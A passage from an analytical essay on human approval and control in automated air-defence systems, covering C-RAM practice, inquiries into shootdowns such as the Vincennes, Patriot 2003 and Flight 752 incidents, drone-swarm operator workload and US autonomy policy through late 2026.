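
None of the three is a first-hand account by an Israeli crew, and each could be true of a different setting or period. They don't establish whether an operator normally has to approve an interception. There is better evidence for what operators do earlier, which is to maintain the map and settings that determine which rockets the system will try to stop.

### C-RAM and the battle captain

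The evidence is much better for the US Army's Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system, or C-RAM, because soldiers described how they used it. C-RAM links radars, alarms and a command post with a trailer-mounted Phalanx gun. The Army sent the first guns to Iraq in May 2005, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a 2006 Pentagon test report. The aim was to let base commanders attack incoming rounds without harming bystanders or friendly aircraft.

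Two speakers at the 2016 ICRC meeting described such systems in incompatible ways. Brian Hall, of the Pentagon's Joint Staff, called C-RAM semi-autonomous, describing it as a mix of human decision-making and automation. Lele classed counter-rocket, artillery and mortar systems in general as fully autonomous in selecting and attacking targets.

Accounts from the time help to settle this:

| Date | Source | What people did |
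|---|---|---|
| April 2007 | Martin, of Raytheon | The gun could work autonomously or with a person in the loop |
| July 2010 | Hiatt, from Baghdad | A battle captain gave the command to fire |
| April 2012 | Kenney, from an Army training base | An operator certified the target |
| July 2013 | Yarbrough, from Afghanistan | A team judged whether the round was a threat |
| November 2017 | Ohio National Guard, from Afghanistan | Soldiers confirmed that the threat was real |

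*Army, Navy team up to protect Victory Base Complex* (Hiatt, 2010), an Army news story, gives the clearest account. The radars calculated where a rocket had come from and where it would land almost immediately after launch. The crew then processed the track. If the airspace was clear and the projectile met the known criteria for a rocket or mortar round, the battle captain gave the command to fire, which is affirmative consent. *C-RAM transforms defense tactics* (Kenney, 2012) also describes a person certifying the target, although less precisely.

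Yarbrough (2013), in *US soldiers increase base defense measures on FOB Shank*, and the Ohio National Guard (2017) don't say who gives the order to fire, but both describe soldiers checking the threat before the gun fires. Hall's description therefore fits how American crews used C-RAM between 2010 and 2017, while Lele's fits what the equipment could do if a crew selected its autonomous mode. Other armies may not follow American practice, since British doctrine, which Bode and Watts quote, also describes an automatic mode in which Phalanx can destroy incoming rockets within "very limited parameters".

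### Why C-RAM crews had time to approve

According to Hiatt, the crews have between three and 30 seconds to react. The Ohio National Guard says its soldiers at Bagram Airfield could identify a possible threat, inform the operations centre, confirm the threat and destroy it within four to five seconds. Goalkeeper takes about as long against a Mach 2 missile, but the Bagram soldiers' process included a human check.

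Part of the explanation is that the gun often has to wait. The mortar shell in the earlier table takes 32 seconds to fly 5 km. If the gun stands near the point of impact and can hit the shell only within about 1.5 km, the shell doesn't come within range until about 24 seconds after launch. A crew can use five of those seconds for approval without delaying the shot, provided the radar picks up the shell early. A rocket fired from much closer would not allow this wait.

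Deciding whether to fire at an incoming mortar shell is also a narrower question than deciding whether to fire at an unknown aircraft. Few harmless objects fly like a mortar shell, and the radar has already estimated where the shell will land. The computer may lack information about a helicopter that is about to cross the line of fire, but soldiers can track the aircraft around the base before an attack starts, so they don't have to locate them all after the alarm sounds.

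Holding fire is also less dangerous than it is on a ship. Yarbrough reports that the alarm sounds whether or not the gun fires, so people can take cover if the crew holds fire because of an aircraft. A warship's crew can brace for impact but can't leave the ship. In the earlier model of expected harm, being able to take cover lowers the harm from a missed attacker, which strengthens the case for making the gun wait for approval.

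Rounds that miss are another danger. Martin notes that the standard naval ammunition could be lethal if it came down on land, so C-RAM fires rounds that destroy themselves in the air. A platoon sergeant told Yarbrough that nearly 200 engagements in Iraq had caused no civilian casualties. This claim comes from a member of the unit, and zero in 200 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.5 per cent per engagement. The crews' practice of checking the airspace may also have helped prevent casualties, so the record can't be used to predict what the gun would do in automatic mode.

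### Where control lies in each design

The table shows where people can exercise control in each system.

| System | Switching it on | Limits set in advance | Approval of each shot | Interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy and Iron Fist | Crew or commander | Threat filters, and protection zones on Trophy | None | Too late at close range |
| Phalanx and Goalkeeper, automatic mode | Ship's officers | Threat filters and barred directions | None | Possible for a few seconds |
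| Phalanx, manual mode | Ship's officers | Threat filters and barred directions | Operator fires | Operator can withhold or stop fire |
| Iron Dome | Battery crew | Defended areas and threat settings | Accounts conflict | Accounts conflict |
| C-RAM, as US crews used it | Base defence crew | Criteria for rockets and shells, barred directions | Battle captain or crew | Crew can withhold fire |

Bode and Watts would not accept most of these as meaningful control. They want the operator to understand how the system works, understand the situation, and be able to question the machine's choice of target at the moment of use. They put less weight on earlier human decisions. By this standard, a tank crew has no control over Trophy's shots at close range, and a sailor has very little over Phalanx in automatic mode. A C-RAM battle captain comes closer, at least on whether the airspace is clear.

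Alan Schuller, a US Marine lawyer who taught at the Naval War College, defended a different test at the 2016 ICRC meeting. In his view, people remain in control if they can reasonably predict that the system will comply with the law, even if nobody makes a decision shortly before it fires. Trophy could pass this test on an open battlefield, where almost anything flying at a tank at rocket speed is a weapon. It might fail in a crowded street if the crew could not predict who would be standing beside the tank.

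The Phalanx accidents give some support to Schuller's emphasis on prediction. On the El Paso and the Jarrett, using the hold-fire control sooner might have helped, but barring the gun from firing toward the other ship would have been more reliable. On the Yūgiri, the officer needed to wait until the aircraft was clear. In each case, somebody could have known where the friendly ship or aircraft was before the gun fired. Keeping that knowledge current is difficult in a real battle, because ships turn and aircraft arrive without warning. Barring the gun from firing toward a friendly ship also leaves a gap through which a missile can come.

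## When people had seconds to decide: errors of haste and hesitation

Official inquiries into disasters larger than the Phalanx accidents describe in more detail what crews knew, how long they had and how they used the time. The crews of two warships, HMS Sheffield in 1982 and USS Stark in 1987, did almost nothing to defend their ships. In five other cases between 1988 and 2024, defenders shot down an airliner or a friendly military aircraft.

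The same questions apply to all seven. Was time really short, or did people only believe it was? Did a machine or a person misidentify the target? And would an approval step, a veto or more time have changed the result?

### Two ships that did not fire

On 4 May 1982, during the Falklands War, two Argentine jets flew in low and launched two Exocets, sea-skimming missiles that travel a little below the speed of sound. One hit the British destroyer Sheffield and killed 20 people. The Royal Navy's board of inquiry, whose full report became public only in 2017, found that another destroyer, HMS Glasgow, had detected the jets and broadcast a warning. Sheffield's air-defence officer was out of the operations room having coffee, and believed the ship was beyond the jets' range. The officer left in charge did not react. A satellite transmission from the ship was blocking the receiver that could have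 picked up the jets' radar. Nobody called the captain or launched chaff, and officers on the bridge watched the missile approach without sounding a warning.

Sheffield's crew had a few minutes from Glasgow's warning, more than the 63 seconds in the worked case for a missile of about this speed. Glasgow's crew used the same minutes to launch chaff. Sheffield had no close-in gun that could fire automatically, and its air-defence missiles were poorly suited to such low targets, so chaff was probably its best chance too. Launching chaff also requires much less certainty than firing a missile, because a false alarm usually wastes only the chaff. Nobody on Sheffield proposed doing anything, so an approval step would have made no difference, but a rule that any crew member could launch chaff on another ship's warning might have helped.

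The crew of the American frigate Stark had even longer. On 17 May 1987 the ship was patrolling the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, in which the United States was not a combatant. An Iraqi jet fired two Exocet missiles at it, apparently by mistake, and killed 37 sailors. An American radar aircraft had reported the jet well beforehand, and the Stark's own radar had tracked it for about ten minutes. The tactical action officer expected it to fly past, as Iraqi jets often did on their way to attack tankers.

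The missiles took about two minutes to arrive, but the crew learned of them from a lookout only seconds before the first one hit. The Phalanx gun was on standby. The Navy's investigation blamed the captain and the tactical action officer for failing to recognise the threat and use the ship's defences. The machines had shown them the jet, but the officers misjudged what its pilot meant to do.

Automatic mode might have helped, because the gun could have fired without an officer first changing his mind about the jet. But the missiles came from ahead, where the ship's structure blocked the gun, so the crew would probably still have had to turn the ship. Leaving the gun in automatic mode throughout the patrol would also have endangered any friendly aircraft that flew fast toward the ship.

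### The airliner that the Vincennes shot down

After the attack on the Stark, the US Navy made it clear to captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. Fourteen months later, on 3 July 1988, the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The Vincennes fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people aboard.

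According to the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, the captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. The crew repeatedly warned the aircraft by radio and got no answer. One operator reported a military identification code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport and picked up a military aircraft on the ground there. Others reported that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, although the ship's recordings showed it climbing. The large screens in front of the captain did not display altitude, so he relied on what his crew called out.

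The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress and expectation had probably distorted how the crew read its data. Kahn and colleagues distinguish errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine did not alert them, from errors of commission, in which they follow its wrong advice. They treat the Vincennes as a different kind of case, in which a bias against the automation caused harm.

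The Vincennes already required its captain's affirmative consent to fire, and he gave it. The captain of the nearby frigate Sides judged within the same few minutes that the aircraft was not a threat. Another minute might have helped the Vincennes if somebody had used it to read the altitude again. Otherwise, its captain would probably have kept hearing the same false report.

### How Patriot took a Tornado for a missile

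The Patriot crew that shot down a British Tornado on the night of 22 March 2003 had the opposite problem: they trusted their computer when it was wrong. The Tornado was the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem, an air base in Kuwait. It had just begun its descent when the missile struck it at 17,938 feet, killing both of its crew instantly.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the Royal Air Force inquiry, reconstructs what the battery's crew saw. They were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol appeared showing an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, heading straight at them. They sent an IFF challenge, received no reply, and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

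The computer classified the Tornado as a missile mainly because the jet's flight path, a descent toward the base, met the programmed criteria for an anti-radiation missile. Those criteria covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world. The inquiry said they should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

Several other safeguards had already failed. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted military mode, would have prevented the engagement. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry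 calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that a machine was working without people.

The crew had about a minute to decide, so ARI's figure of less than ten seconds for one of the 2003 shootdowns can't be right if it refers to this one. A minute is probably too short to build an air picture the crew had never had, but the inquiry thought waiting would have helped, because the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. Their training, however, taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and put little emphasis on recognising false alarms.

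Waiting seemed dangerous to the battery's crew because they believed the missile was coming for their own radar. They could have switched the radar off so that such a missile would have no signal to follow. But some missiles store the signal's location, and with the radar off the crew could not have watched for the ballistic missiles they were there to stop.

The summary says that the crew launched the missile but does not give the engagement mode. Hawley implies that Patriot was in automatic mode at the time. The crew had a minute to veto the shot if he is right, or to approve it if he is not. In either mode they would have seen the same symbol, received no IFF response and relied on the same training, so using the other mode would probably not have saved the Tornado.

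### The order to get ready

After that accident, commanders wanted a second look before Patriot fired. According to Hawley, they had batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. The computer could then select a target but could not shoot at it until somebody consented by returning a launcher to ready.

On 2 April 2003, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning to prepare for a possible shot. But the batteries under him were still in automatic mode, which he either did not know or forgot under pressure, so the first launcher to become ready fired.

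The interceptor was a PAC-3, a newer Patriot missile that uses its own seeker to find its target at the end of the flight and destroys it by direct impact. The seeker was searching for a ballistic missile but found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

Nobody consciously decided to fire. The consent step failed because one action meant both "prepare" and "shoot". A separate fire command would at least have let the director prepare without shooting. He might still have approved the shot, since the false track looked like a real attack, but he would have had longer to notice the error. There was no real deadline because no missile was coming, although the director had no way to be sure of that.

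An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because, in its view, he had enough evidence to stop the interceptor after launch. Hawley thinks the board was judging with hindsight. The crew had shot at what the system had identified as a ballistic missile, and he doubts they knew for certain they had hit an F/A-18. To stop the interceptor after launch, they would have had to realise during its short flight that the ballistic missile had never existed.

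### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, examined Patriot's performance in the war. Most of its report is classified, but according to the public summary, Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft and was allowed to defend itself only against anti-radiation missiles.

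The board also discusses a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American pilot attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. It says the data are often insufficient to establish exact causes, but it identifies three weaknesses.

Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly. Training exercises had already shown this many times, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The board also found that Patriot, Aegis and radar aircraft lacked the links and software to share and match their tracks, although people assumed they were doing so. A battery could therefore be "very much alone". The third problem was that Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

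With so many friendly flights, a missing IFF reply was weak evidence that a track was hostile. If only 1 per cent of the 41,000 sorties had flown with an IFF that did not answer, there would have been 410 such friendly flights and nine enemy missiles, or about 46 flights for each missile. The crew therefore needed other evidence, such as the flight path, and in the Tornado's case the flight-path criteria were too loose.

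The board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more oversight and control, with new software, displays and training. It expected future wars to be harder, because Patriot might have to fight missiles and aircraft at the same time. After the British inquiry, the head of the RAF's Strike Command asked for an IFF check with a controller after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. These measures would help even a crew with no extra time, because they make the track's label more reliable before anyone has to judge it.

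The most drastic change came immediately after the loss of the F/A-18, when every Patriot shot began to require Air Force approval, even in self-defence. According to Hawley, this largely removed Patriot from the fighting. Patriot did not fire again in that war, but Iraq also launched no more ballistic missiles toward Patriot units, so the war did not show how much the rule would have weakened missile defence.

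### Flight 752 and the approval that never came

On 8 January 2020, Iranian air defence shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 minutes after it left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Iran had fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected retaliation, but it had not closed its airspace to airliners.

Iran's accident investigators reported that a mobile missile unit had failed to realign its radar properly after moving. The resulting 107-degree error made an airliner climbing away from the airport appear to be approaching Tehran from the southwest. The operator tried to report the target to a coordination centre, but the message did not get through. The rules forbade him to fire without approval, but he fired a missile about 45 seconds after detecting the aircraft and a second about half a minute later.

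A Revolutionary Guards commander said publicly that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile and had ten seconds to decide. According to the investigators' timeline, he had more than four times as long. He may have felt he had only ten seconds, but no published record can settle whether he did. The people who set up the radar introduced an error, the display reproduced it, and the operator treated the result as a threat.

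The operator was already required to get approval before firing, but the equipment did not enforce this. A lock that required a launch code from the coordination centre would probably have prevented the shooting. It would also have disarmed the unit whenever its communications failed, which is likely in a real attack. A Canadian government team that examined the case in 2021 concluded that the operator had probably acted on his own, but blamed senior Iranian officials for the conditions that made such a mistake likely.

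### The Gettysburg's five minutes

In December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the carrier Harry S. Truman's group in the Red Sea. One night that month, Houthi forces in Yemen answered American strikes with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the crew expected. Late that night, the cruiser fired at two F/A-18 fighters returning to the carrier, after misidentifying one of them as an anti-ship cruise missile.

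Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, puts both launches between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. Nobody died. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

The Tornado's IFF had failed unnoticed. According to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the sailors on watch did not realise that their ship's IFF was faulty either. Link 16, the data network that shares positions between ships and aircraft, had been out for about three hours that evening. The crew had also reduced their main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots. They believed that all friendly aircraft were back on the carrier,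 and had labelled the two jets "unknown".

The captain decided to fire on jets he had mistaken for missiles, on a night when a real missile attack was possible. Investigators said he had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain it, but they still judged the decision wrong given the information he had. Published accounts do not give the Aegis setting or how long he had to decide, so it is unclear how urgent the threat looked on his screen.

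Air Force Times reports that at 11:25 the carrier group's legal officer saw friendly markings on a track that others had identified as a missile. Then someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. Only a veto within seconds could have stopped the second missile, but an order to hold fire within the next minute would still have protected the third jet, which survived without one.

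The Gettysburg incident involved both haste and hesitation. The ship fired too readily at a track that nobody had properly identified, and then people were slow to order it to stop.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames poor joint training, weak cross-checking on the cruiser and a lack of cohesion across the group. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group. The Navy later found the same IFF software problem on other ships, and officers told TWZ that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. A working IFF system, or a crew that knew its IFF was broken, would have helped more than extra seconds to decide.

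### Early evidence from the war with Iran

The 2026 fighting with Iran has produced more cases, but little information about them is public so far. On 2 March, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), a statement from the US command for the Middle East, attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences.

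Later reports, including one from the Wall Street Journal relayed by TWZ, pointed to a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter rather than a ground-based missile battery. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* says the pilot may have been responding to Iranian drones. If the fighter was responsible, the incident has more to do with how a pilot identifies other aircraft than with automatic air defence.

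On 4 December an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz after a series of drone and missile threats, and the pilot ejected safely. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the investigation continues and that the Pentagon will now call such events "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". The questions about time, identification and approval cannot yet be answered for either incident.

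A drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait early in the war looks like a different kind of failure. An official quoted in MPR News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded U.S. defenses* (2026) said an Army investigation found that the drone evaded the defences. If the defenders never had a usable track, neither a faster human decision nor an automatic one would have saved the soldiers.

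### Comparing the cases

| Case | Time for a decision | Source of the error | Who decided | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheffield, 1982 | A few minutes | Officer did not act on a warning | Nobody | 20 |
| Stark, 1987 | About ten minutes to judge the jet | Officers misjudged the pilot's intent | Officers held fire | 37 |
| Vincennes, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | Crew misread correct data | Captain | 290 |
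| Tornado, 2003 | About a minute | Computer's criteria, failed IFF | Battery crew | 2 |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Not published | False radar track | Computer, after an ambiguous order | 1 |
| Flight 752, 2020 | About 45 seconds | Misaligned radar, operator's judgement | Operator, without approval | 176 |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Not published | Failed IFF, crew's false belief | Captain | 0 |

In the five wrongful shootings, the defenders could safely have waited because the target was not attacking. They had no way to know that, so the fair measure of the time they had is how soon the attack they feared would have arrived. No inquiry that published a figure put this at less than about 45 seconds. The people in these cases had time to think, at least briefly, and still made a fatal mistake, so the cases are little guide to how a tank crew would decide in half a second.

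These incidents count against the idea that a human decision is a reliable safeguard. The captains of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg approved their ships' shots, and an operator fired at Flight 752 on his own judgement. A stricter approval rule would have made the clearest difference in the cases of the F/A-18 and Flight 752, where the equipment allowed a launch that nobody had properly authorised.

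Extra time helps if better information arrives before it runs out. The Tornado was about to change course, which would probably have corrected the computer's label. The operator in Tehran was waiting for an answer from people who may have known about the airliner. But the right information was already on board the Vincennes, and the Stark's officers had watched the jet for ten minutes without becoming more suspicious.

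In four of the five wrongful shootings, the defenders thought they were firing at a missile. In the fifth, the crew of the Vincennes thought they were firing at a fighter. An exemption for inbound munitions like the one ARI proposes could therefore have covered the other four.

### Why the cases give no error rate

These cases are well documented because something went badly wrong. Correctly shooting down a missile may earn a crew only a line in a press release, and crews may never report that they nearly shot down an airliner. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with Patriot in 1991 that never became accidents. Hesitation is probably even harder to count, because a crew that reacts too late to a missile that misses has little reason to report it.

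The death tolls don't show which error is more dangerous either. The five wrongful shootings killed 469 people and the two failures to respond killed 57, but 466 of the 469 were on two airliners. The selection also favours countries that publish inquiries. The American, British and Iranian investigators all examined their own side's forces or equipment.

Patriot's record in 2003 comes closest to giving an error rate, but the rate depends on whether one counts sorties or engagements. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 sorties, or one per 20,500. But it made only 11 engagements, nine against real missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so nearly one engagement in five was a mistake. With the same equipment and crews, the share of mistakes would probably have been lower if Iraq had fired hundreds of missiles, although the crews would have had less time to examine each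 track.

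## Drone swarms and attacks in large numbers

Patriot crews in 2003 faced nine threatening missiles in a month. Defenders in Ukraine and the Gulf have since faced hundreds of drones in a night. Most of those drones are far slower than a supersonic missile, so the problem is how many arrive at once. An attack drone flying at 50 metres per second takes almost seven minutes to cover 20 km, which is plenty of time to check one track. If 60 arrive together, an operator has about seven seconds for each.

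People often call any attack by many drones a swarm, but the word also has a narrower meaning. Drones in a coordinated swarm exchange information and adjust to one another, for example by sending more drones to a target that earlier ones missed. In a salvo, many weapons arrive at about the same time, but each flies its own route. Either can saturate a defence. An operator can approve fire at a whole salvo more safely than at a whole swarm, because the drones in a salvo will probably continue as they were when the operator looked, while a swarm might split up or change targets seconds later. Reports of recent attacks give the number of drones but rarely establish whether they coordinated in flight.

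### How many operators sixty drones need

Suppose 60 drones come within range of a base's weapons over 120 seconds, and an operator needs 12 seconds to check each one and approve a shot. One operator can handle ten drones in that time, so the base needs six operators, and none of them can pause, repeat a check or consult a colleague.

The base needs fewer people if they can start before the drones are in range:

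m = (N × c)/(T + E)

Here m is the number of operators, N the number of drones, c the seconds each check takes, T the period over which the drones come into range, and E the head start in seconds. Three operators are enough with a two-minute head start, and one could check all 60 drones with a ten-minute head start. If the drones fly at 50 metres per second, a ten-minute head start requires tracking the first one when it is still 30 km out of range. However, an approval given ten minutes early may be out of date by the time the weapon fires.

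Bunching has the opposite effect. If half the drones come into range in the first 30 seconds, six operators with no head start check 15 of them in that time and have 15 waiting. They check the last of these about 30 seconds late, after it has flown another 1.5 km. Operators may also become less accurate as the number of tracks rises, as the volunteers did in the US Air Force experiment with red circles.

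But sometimes guns, rather than approval, limit the defence. If the base has one gun that needs five seconds for each drone, it can shoot at only 24 drones in the 120 seconds. Three operators can approve targets as fast as that gun can engage them, so removing the operators would not let it shoot at more drones. The base would do better to buy a second gun.

### Approving a group instead of a drone

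Software can reduce the operators' work without taking over all of it. The table gives illustrative times for several arrangements against the same 60 drones, with no head start.

| Arrangement | Work left for people | Operators needed | Judgement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate approval | 60 checks of 12 seconds | 6 | None |
| Automatic assignment of weapons | 60 checks of 8 seconds | 4 | Which weapon to use, and where debris may fall |
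| Priority rules | 20 checks of 12 seconds | 2 | Whether the other 40 tracks are really hostile |
| Group approval | 5 checks of 20 seconds | 1 | Whether each track belongs in its group |
| Approval of the whole raid | 1 check of 60 seconds | 1 | Everything about individual tracks |

Automatic assignment removes the least human control, because a person still looks at every track. Priority rules can preserve as much control if they only put the most urgent tracks at the top of the queue. They can also drop drones that threaten nothing of value, as Iron Dome does with rockets, although drones, unlike most rockets, can change course. In the version in the table, the computer fires at the 40 tracks it classifies as clear and sends people only the 20 doubtful ones. That works badly when the computer misclassifies a track with high confidence. The Tornado's flight path matched Patriot's criteria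 for a missile, so under a rule like this, the track might never have been sent to a person.

With group approval, the software groups tracks with similar speed, height and direction, and the operator approves 12 at once. If each track independently has a 1 per cent chance of being something other than an attacking drone, the chance of at least one mistake is 11 per cent in a group of 12 and 45 per cent across the whole raid. The operator may notice an odd track in a group, but has less than two seconds to check each one.

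Much depends on whether the operator approves a list of tracks or an area. An aircraft that arrives after the operator approves a list needs its own approval. Approving an area is an advance authorisation, even if it happens only a few seconds before the weapon fires, because the weapon will fire at anything that enters the area and meets the criteria.

### Recent attacks

Russia has attacked Ukraine with hundreds of drones at a time. In July 2025 it launched 728 in one night, most of them toward Lutsk, and Ukraine said it destroyed 711, according to Meduza's *Russia launches record 728 drones at Ukraine, targeting western city* (2025). Two months later Russia launched 805 drones and decoys. An Associated Press report in DT Next, an Indian newspaper, says Ukraine shot down or otherwise neutralised 747, while 56 drones struck targets in 37 places. By June 2026 Russia's record for a single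 day was 948 drones, according to Meduza's *Ukraine sends 992 drones at Russia in a single day* (2026).

On a more ordinary night that month, Russia launched 236 drones. Ukraine reported shooting down 215 and recorded 17 hits, according to *Повітряні сили*, a report from Radio Free Europe's Ukrainian service.

Ukraine now sends even more drones into Russia. In August 2026 Russia said it had destroyed 822 overnight, and Moscow's mayor said about 600 had been heading for the capital (OPB, *Ukraine launches one of its largest aerial attacks of the war*, 2026). *Ukraine launches record drone barrage on Russia, Moscow says 1,336 drones intercepted* (Bishnu J, 2026) reported a new overnight record in November. Russia publishes only the number it intercepts, so nobody can calculate a success rate from these figures.

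The United Arab Emirates detected 541 Iranian drones in the first two days of the 2026 war and said it intercepted 506, according to Times of Oman's *UAE air defence intercepts 152 ballistic missiles, over 500 drones* (2026). The other 35 fell inside the country. The UAE also destroyed 152 of 165 ballistic missiles, and the other 13 fell into the sea. Janes (2026) reported that the country had engaged 1,977 drones, 433 ballistic missiles and 19 cruise missiles by the end of March. The Gulf states had intercepted more than 7,000 missiles and drones by June, according to Gulf Times' *Gulf states have intercepted over 7,000 Iranian missiles, drones* (2026). Bahrain was still reporting attacks in mid-November.

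In April 2024, Iran attacked Israel with about 170 drones, 30 cruise missiles and 120 ballistic missiles. The Israeli military said that it and its allies stopped 99 per cent of them. The drones took hours to arrive, and fighter pilots shot down many of them on the way. The US military said that American and British forces shot down 18 drones and three missiles during a Houthi attack in the Red Sea on 9 January 2024.

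These reports seldom describe the crews, so they don't establish how often a person approved each shot. The totals cover many hours and a whole country, so they are weak evidence that people can't keep up. At 12 seconds each, checking 728 drones takes about 2.4 hours, and checking 1,336 takes about 4.5. One person could theoretically do either in a night if the drones came at even intervals and nobody had to check one twice. In practice, drones bunch together, and crews in different regions may have to identify the same one again. Judging the load on a crew would require knowing how many drones came within its reach in the busiest few minutes, which the published figures don't include.

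In the attacks on Ukraine and the Emirates for which the numbers of drones launched and stopped are both available, defenders reported stopping between 91 and 98 per cent. The rate was no lower on the nights with 700 or 800 drones than on the night with 236. These are the defenders' own counts, from different times and places, but they show no threshold above which defences collapse.

### From Pelini to Gainey

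In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements at the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, said "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". According to ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI*, he said policy required a person to authorise the engagement at some point in the decision cycle. He also foresaw swarms of hundreds or thousands of drones, and he wanted a system to counter them that would quickly offer firing solutions to an operator or "operate within a set of parameters". The second option sounds like advance authorisation.

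Pelini's account was stricter than the Pentagon's directive on autonomy, which, as Work and Horowitz read it, does not require a human in the loop. The current version, *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), exempts some defences against saturation attacks from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need. The exemption covers supervised autonomous systems that defend occupied bases and vehicles, provided they don't select people as targets. Pelini may have been describing the rules of engagement for drone defence at the time.

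His director in 2021 was Sean Gainey, who by August 2025 was a lieutenant general leading the Army's Space and Missile Defense Command. Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reports that Gainey wanted future defences to be accurate and trustworthy enough to destroy drones and missiles without involving a human. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said.

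His quoted words are slightly weaker than that summary. He wanted a system that could identify a threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor", which it could do while still waiting for approval to fire. He also thought adding sensors, intelligence and people was more important than relying on autonomous weapons alone. At the same conference, Dan Wald of the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton said AI could help to track and intercept missiles without necessarily removing human oversight of firing, according to another Defense One report (2025).

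Gainey was describing a goal, but a policy change may follow. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum ordering an update of the directive. US senator Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version reduced commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement over force. The update was still pending in July, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The article adds that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. For those weapons, the Pentagon could remove the approval step without buying anything new.

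### What counter-drone units may do in late 2026

The most detailed public rules cover military bases inside the United States. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed them in December 2025. The Defense Department summarises them in *JIATF-401 Announces Updated Guidance to Counter Drone Threats in the Homeland* (JIATF-401 is its counter-drone task force). Commanders may now act against drones beyond the base's fence. They may treat unauthorised surveillance of a protected site as a threat, and may use the "totality of circumstances" to judge whether a drone is a threat. Trained contractors may operate the counter-drone equipment.

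These rules give commanders more freedom, but a person still makes the judgement. Commanders must also coordinate with civil aviation authorities. The task force's director, Brigadier General Matt Ross, told Breaking Defense (*Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’*, 2026) that a commander would have to explain which sensors and electromagnetic weapons the base planned to use and make sure they did not interfere with nearby airports.

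Hegseth has since tried to speed up permissions. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he ordered officials to approve radio frequencies and software for counter-drone equipment faster. Under a revised memo of 5 November, officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use such equipment as a "risk of inaction", according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). The memo covers buying, fielding and permission to use weapons, and does not direct units to let them fire without a person. It could still affect judgement, because an official who must report every refusal, but not every approval that turns out badly, has a reason to approve.

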